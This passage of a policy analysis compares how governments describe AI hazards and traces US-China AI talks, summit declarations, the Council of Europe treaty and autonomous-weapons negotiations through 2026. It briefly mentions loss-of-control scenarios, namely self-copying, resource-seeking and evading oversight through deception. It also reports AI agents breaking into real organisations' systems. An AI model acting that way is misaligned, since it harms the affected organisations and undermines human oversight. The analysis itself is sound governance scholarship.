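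NeurIPS has weaknesses as a host. AI companies help to fund it, and many of their staff attend. Bommasani believes that conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. Such rules may satisfy scientists more than they satisfy foreign governments that regard those companies as competitors. The researchers who attend also know machine learning well, but not necessarily its hazards. Most of the people Field invited had published there, and most of those who replied knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. NeurIPS researchers would need to work with biologists to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

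## How far do governments agree on AI hazards, and what have they signed?

The United States, China, the European Union and Britain have all acknowledged in official texts that AI could help people make biological weapons and that people could lose control of AI systems. They give similar accounts of how AI could help people make these weapons, but not of how people could lose control.

### The same hazards in four official texts

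The table compares the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024, and a discussion paper that the British government published before its 2023 AI safety summit.

| Government | How AI could lead to biological weapons | How people could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Powerful models may offer new help with developing weapons | Nobody fully understands how models work, so their behaviour is hard to predict where lives are at stake |
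| China | Models absorb knowledge about weapons in training, and extremists could obtain it | Systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control |
| European Union | Models lower the barriers to developing weapons | Models could copy themselves or act against human intent |
| Britain | Models give novices help that used to require an expert | People hand over important decisions, or systems seek influence of their own |

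All four governments describe roughly the same way that AI could contribute to a biological attack, which is by supplying knowledge that the attacker lacks. Their remedies differ but don't conflict. Under the American plan, institutions with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, while the EU requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. A treaty could include both measures, since an attacker needs both knowledge and materials.

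The American and Chinese documents differ greatly on loss of control. The American plan treats unpredictable models mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other critical work, and proposes research to make them more reliable. The Chinese framework describes systems that turn against their operators. A government that took that danger seriously would have a reason to limit how autonomous or capable AI systems become, whereas one that worried about reliability might want to solve the problem and then deploy them faster. But the framework is non-binding guidance, and China has not slowed its own AI development because of it.

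Both governments also count each other's conduct among the dangers. Under the American plan, officials must check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda, and the Chinese framework lists foreign export restrictions as a threat to the AI supply chain. Even if the two governments fully agreed about both dangers, they might be no closer to a treaty.

Official positions can change without any change in the science. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. A study that coded only British texts from 2023 would miss this change.

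### How much do American and Chinese documents overlap?

Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of the two countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read more than 40 government and company policy documents in the original languages and coded the risks and governance approaches in each, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for consulting many kinds of stakeholders, and interest in using AI to improve safety.

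The study's method works well for finding topics on which talks could start, which was its aim. It provides weaker evidence on whether the two governments could conclude a treaty. No government favours unreliable systems, so overlap on reliability is easy to find and commits neither side to anything. Company documents also show what firms believe or want to be seen to believe, which may differ from their government's view. The study came out shortly before the Trump administration published its own AI plan.

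Overlap also falls when a coder records mechanisms as well as hazards. In the table above, the American and Chinese texts share both hazards, an overlap of 100 per cent. If a coder instead recorded causal links, the texts would share one of five, or 20 per cent. Both link a model's knowledge to weapons, but each has two links that the other lacks. The American plan links poor understanding to unpredictable behaviour, and that behaviour to failures in critical uses. The Chinese framework links rapid progress to systems that gather resources, and those systems to a contest for control. Another coder could divide the links differently, but overlap would probably still fall.

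### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table", with no concrete results. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had also agreed to a second round of talks, but it had not taken place by the time Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. There, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

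US and Chinese officials met more often before Xi's return visit in September. Domino Theory reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles for emerging technologies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

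The two governments published separate accounts of the outcome. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording is mainly from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
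| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

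The last Chinese entry comes from a foreign ministry statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for AI in general, so a future text on "SI incidents" could cover every AI system or almost none.

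Neither version names a hazard, so people who disagree about AI's main danger could endorse both. China's account of the leaders' talks on 24 September is slightly more specific. In it, Xi said the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). That phrase suggests harm done by people. He also called for keeping AI under human control, which may refer to harm done by the systems themselves.

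In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September texts. He expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. But he warned against illusions and said that their interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

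Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. At the summit Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed care, and said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of it. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the American government had not yet published its own account.

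The most specific result came from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement appears broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to switching a system on.

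### Warnings and talks, but no limits

| Subject | Status after Shenzhen |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and benefits | Agreed in writing by both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in writing, without a published definition of an incident |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Expected by Bessent, absent from the September texts |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Reported by Bessent, in no written statement |
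| Limits on training, computing power or the release of models | None |
| Inspection or other verification | None |
| American chip exports to China | Tightened two days before Trump arrived |

The September texts create a procedure and set no rules about AI development that either side could break. They require very little by the measure of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, because neither government has to build, test or release AI systems differently. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

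The channel could still prevent harm by stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a scenario in which AI agents accidentally get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government has an obvious way to reassure the other.

Whether a message would reassure anyone depends on who else would send it. Suppose China detects an American AI agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington would send a warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks, then receiving one lowers China's estimate to

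(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. But if an attacker would also send the warning 80 per cent of the time to cover its tracks, China's estimate stays at 20 per cent. The channel would be more useful if each side also promised evidence that is hard to fake, such as logs of what the agent did. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was not even clear in September what kinds of notification each side would give.

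Shared fears about military AI are also vague about how it would cause harm. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there were still no concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start, escalate or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the two governments can both want a human in charge and still disagree about which decisions are dangerous to automate.

### Four summits, four declarations

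The declaration from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, best combines a clear statement of hazards with important signatories. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU accepted that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They mentioned risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology and distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, but didn't set any limits.

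In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two AI abilities that might count as severe risks: helping people without state backing to make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example through deception or self-copying. They also promised to work on thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign.

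The Paris summit of February 2025 issued a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, with no thresholds and little about catastrophic hazards. About 60 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. A count of signatures would not show that Britain wanted more about some of the hazards, while the United States wanted less regulation of them.

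Both countries were among the about 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration is voluntary and deals mostly with access to AI, economic growth and skills.

Participation roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the declarations included less about how AI could cause a catastrophe. This resembles Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, which holds that an agreement requiring everyone's consent can go only as far as the least enthusiastic party will accept. But France and India also deliberately shifted the summits they hosted towards economic opportunity, and many of the new signatories had never been invited to Bletchley.

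### A treaty about a different hazard

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature that September. China did not take part in the negotiations.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess and reduce risks to all three. It exempts national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Governments can apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way. It comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

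The treaty's main concerns are harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions, which the AI ethics network has documented. It did not result from consensus on pathogens or loss of control. It also requires little of the EU, which plans to apply it through the AI Act, whose rules are already more detailed.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once switched on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard to judge beforehand whether an attack will spare civilians.

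Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, its group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. The governments could not decide either, and on 21 November they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

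About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. In October, 163 states supported a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, but General Assembly votes do not bind the convention.

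This case fits poorly with the claim about consensus. Government experts had made progress on what the rules might contain, and most states wanted to go further, but the states with the most to lose militarily could block them. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, so the most important military powers would probably not join a treaty with stronger rules.

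### How the multilateral results score

These ratings are judgements based on the texts and on what has followed.

| Result | Conclusion | Participation | Depth | Compliance | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China | Very low | Little to comply with | Indirect, through research and testing bodies |
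| Seoul, 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Low | Poor, since the Paris statement contained no thresholds | Little sign of any |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | Very low | Little to comply with | Little sign of any |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Declaration | About 90 countries and organisations | Very low | Voluntary | Too early to tell |
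| Council of Europe, 2024 | Treaty | Mostly European countries and their partners, without China | Low to moderate | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | No treaty, only two more years of work | 128 parties to the convention | None yet | None to measure | None yet |

The Bletchley summit's most lasting result may be the evidence it helped to produce. The summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and Britain and the United States announced their first AI safety institutes around the same time. A declaration with almost no obligations can still matter if it funds research that later negotiators rely on, much as the Mediterranean plan did.

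### Building a shared account

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly also established a scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year the panel must summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and present the summary to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

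The UN panel's mandate limits the consensus it can build. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel may assess whether a safeguard works but not tell governments to adopt it. It also covers only civilian uses of AI, which leaves autonomous weapons to diplomats. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation said that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. Better evidence about AI would not answer that objection, because it concerns the institution itself.

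A group of researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School had foreseen part of the problem. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), they argued that no single body could be politically representative, scientifically independent and fast enough to keep up with AI. They proposed two:

1. The UN would produce broad reports on AI, with governments closely involved so that they accept the results.
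2. Independent scientists would write a narrower report every year on the risks of advanced AI.

The UN panel resembles the first of these, though its members are more independent of governments than the proposal envisaged, and the International AI Safety Report resembles the second. Dividing the work this way eases the conflict between credibility and legitimacy that Clark and colleagues described, but a government that dislikes one report can now cite the other. The researchers wanted the two processes to be coordinated partly for this reason. Coordination would not help with a government that rejects both, and the United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

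### Why did Washington and Beijing start talking?

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May 2026, and AI companies began to disclose that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems only in July. The incidents therefore can't have caused the decision to talk, although a related worry may have contributed. Geopolitechs had already asked whether Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, was restarting the talks.

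The incidents are a better explanation for the alert channel. The American side proposed it in September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into several websites, and it would deal with this kind of event. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* also links the leaders' concern about unsupervised agents to these episodes. But officials might have proposed a channel anyway, because crisis hotlines are a standard diplomatic tool and the two militaries were working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

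The timing offers weaker evidence that growing expert consensus influenced governments. Chinese and Western scientists published their red lines two months before the first official talks in 2024, but the governments then went two years without holding the second round they had agreed on. Surveys in late 2025 and early 2026 still showed wide disagreement among experts about loss of control, the danger that Xi's call for "human control" most naturally describes. Experts and governments agree much more on how AI could help with biological weapons, yet the AI clause in the September texts does not mention these weapons. If expert consensus had set the agenda, governments would more likely have addressed biological weapons than loss of control.

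Trade is a third possible explanation. The eight points China published in September also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and two pandas for Atlanta. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by NDTV, said China needed to stop a "spiral" of American export controls, and friendly talks on AI might help. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen after his party lost the midterm elections on 3 November. That could explain his enthusiasm for the November meeting but not the channel, which came before the elections.

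Rivalry is the least testable of these explanations, because observers use it in opposite ways. Chan thinks Trump felt able to approve talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) think Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If both a lead and the fear of losing one lead to talks, rivalry would predict talks in either case. Rivalry better explains what the two governments left out, since each would expect limits on development to set it back in the race.

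All of this happened within about seven months and involved the same two leaders, who were also negotiating over tariffs, chips and military contacts. No comparable pair of AI powers went through the same months without the incidents or without a trade dispute. The decision to talk came before the incidents and the decision to exchange warnings came after them, but this order doesn't show whether either decision depended on what AI experts believed. A historian with access to the internal papers could check whether officials raised their estimate of the danger after July and cited it when they proposed the channel.
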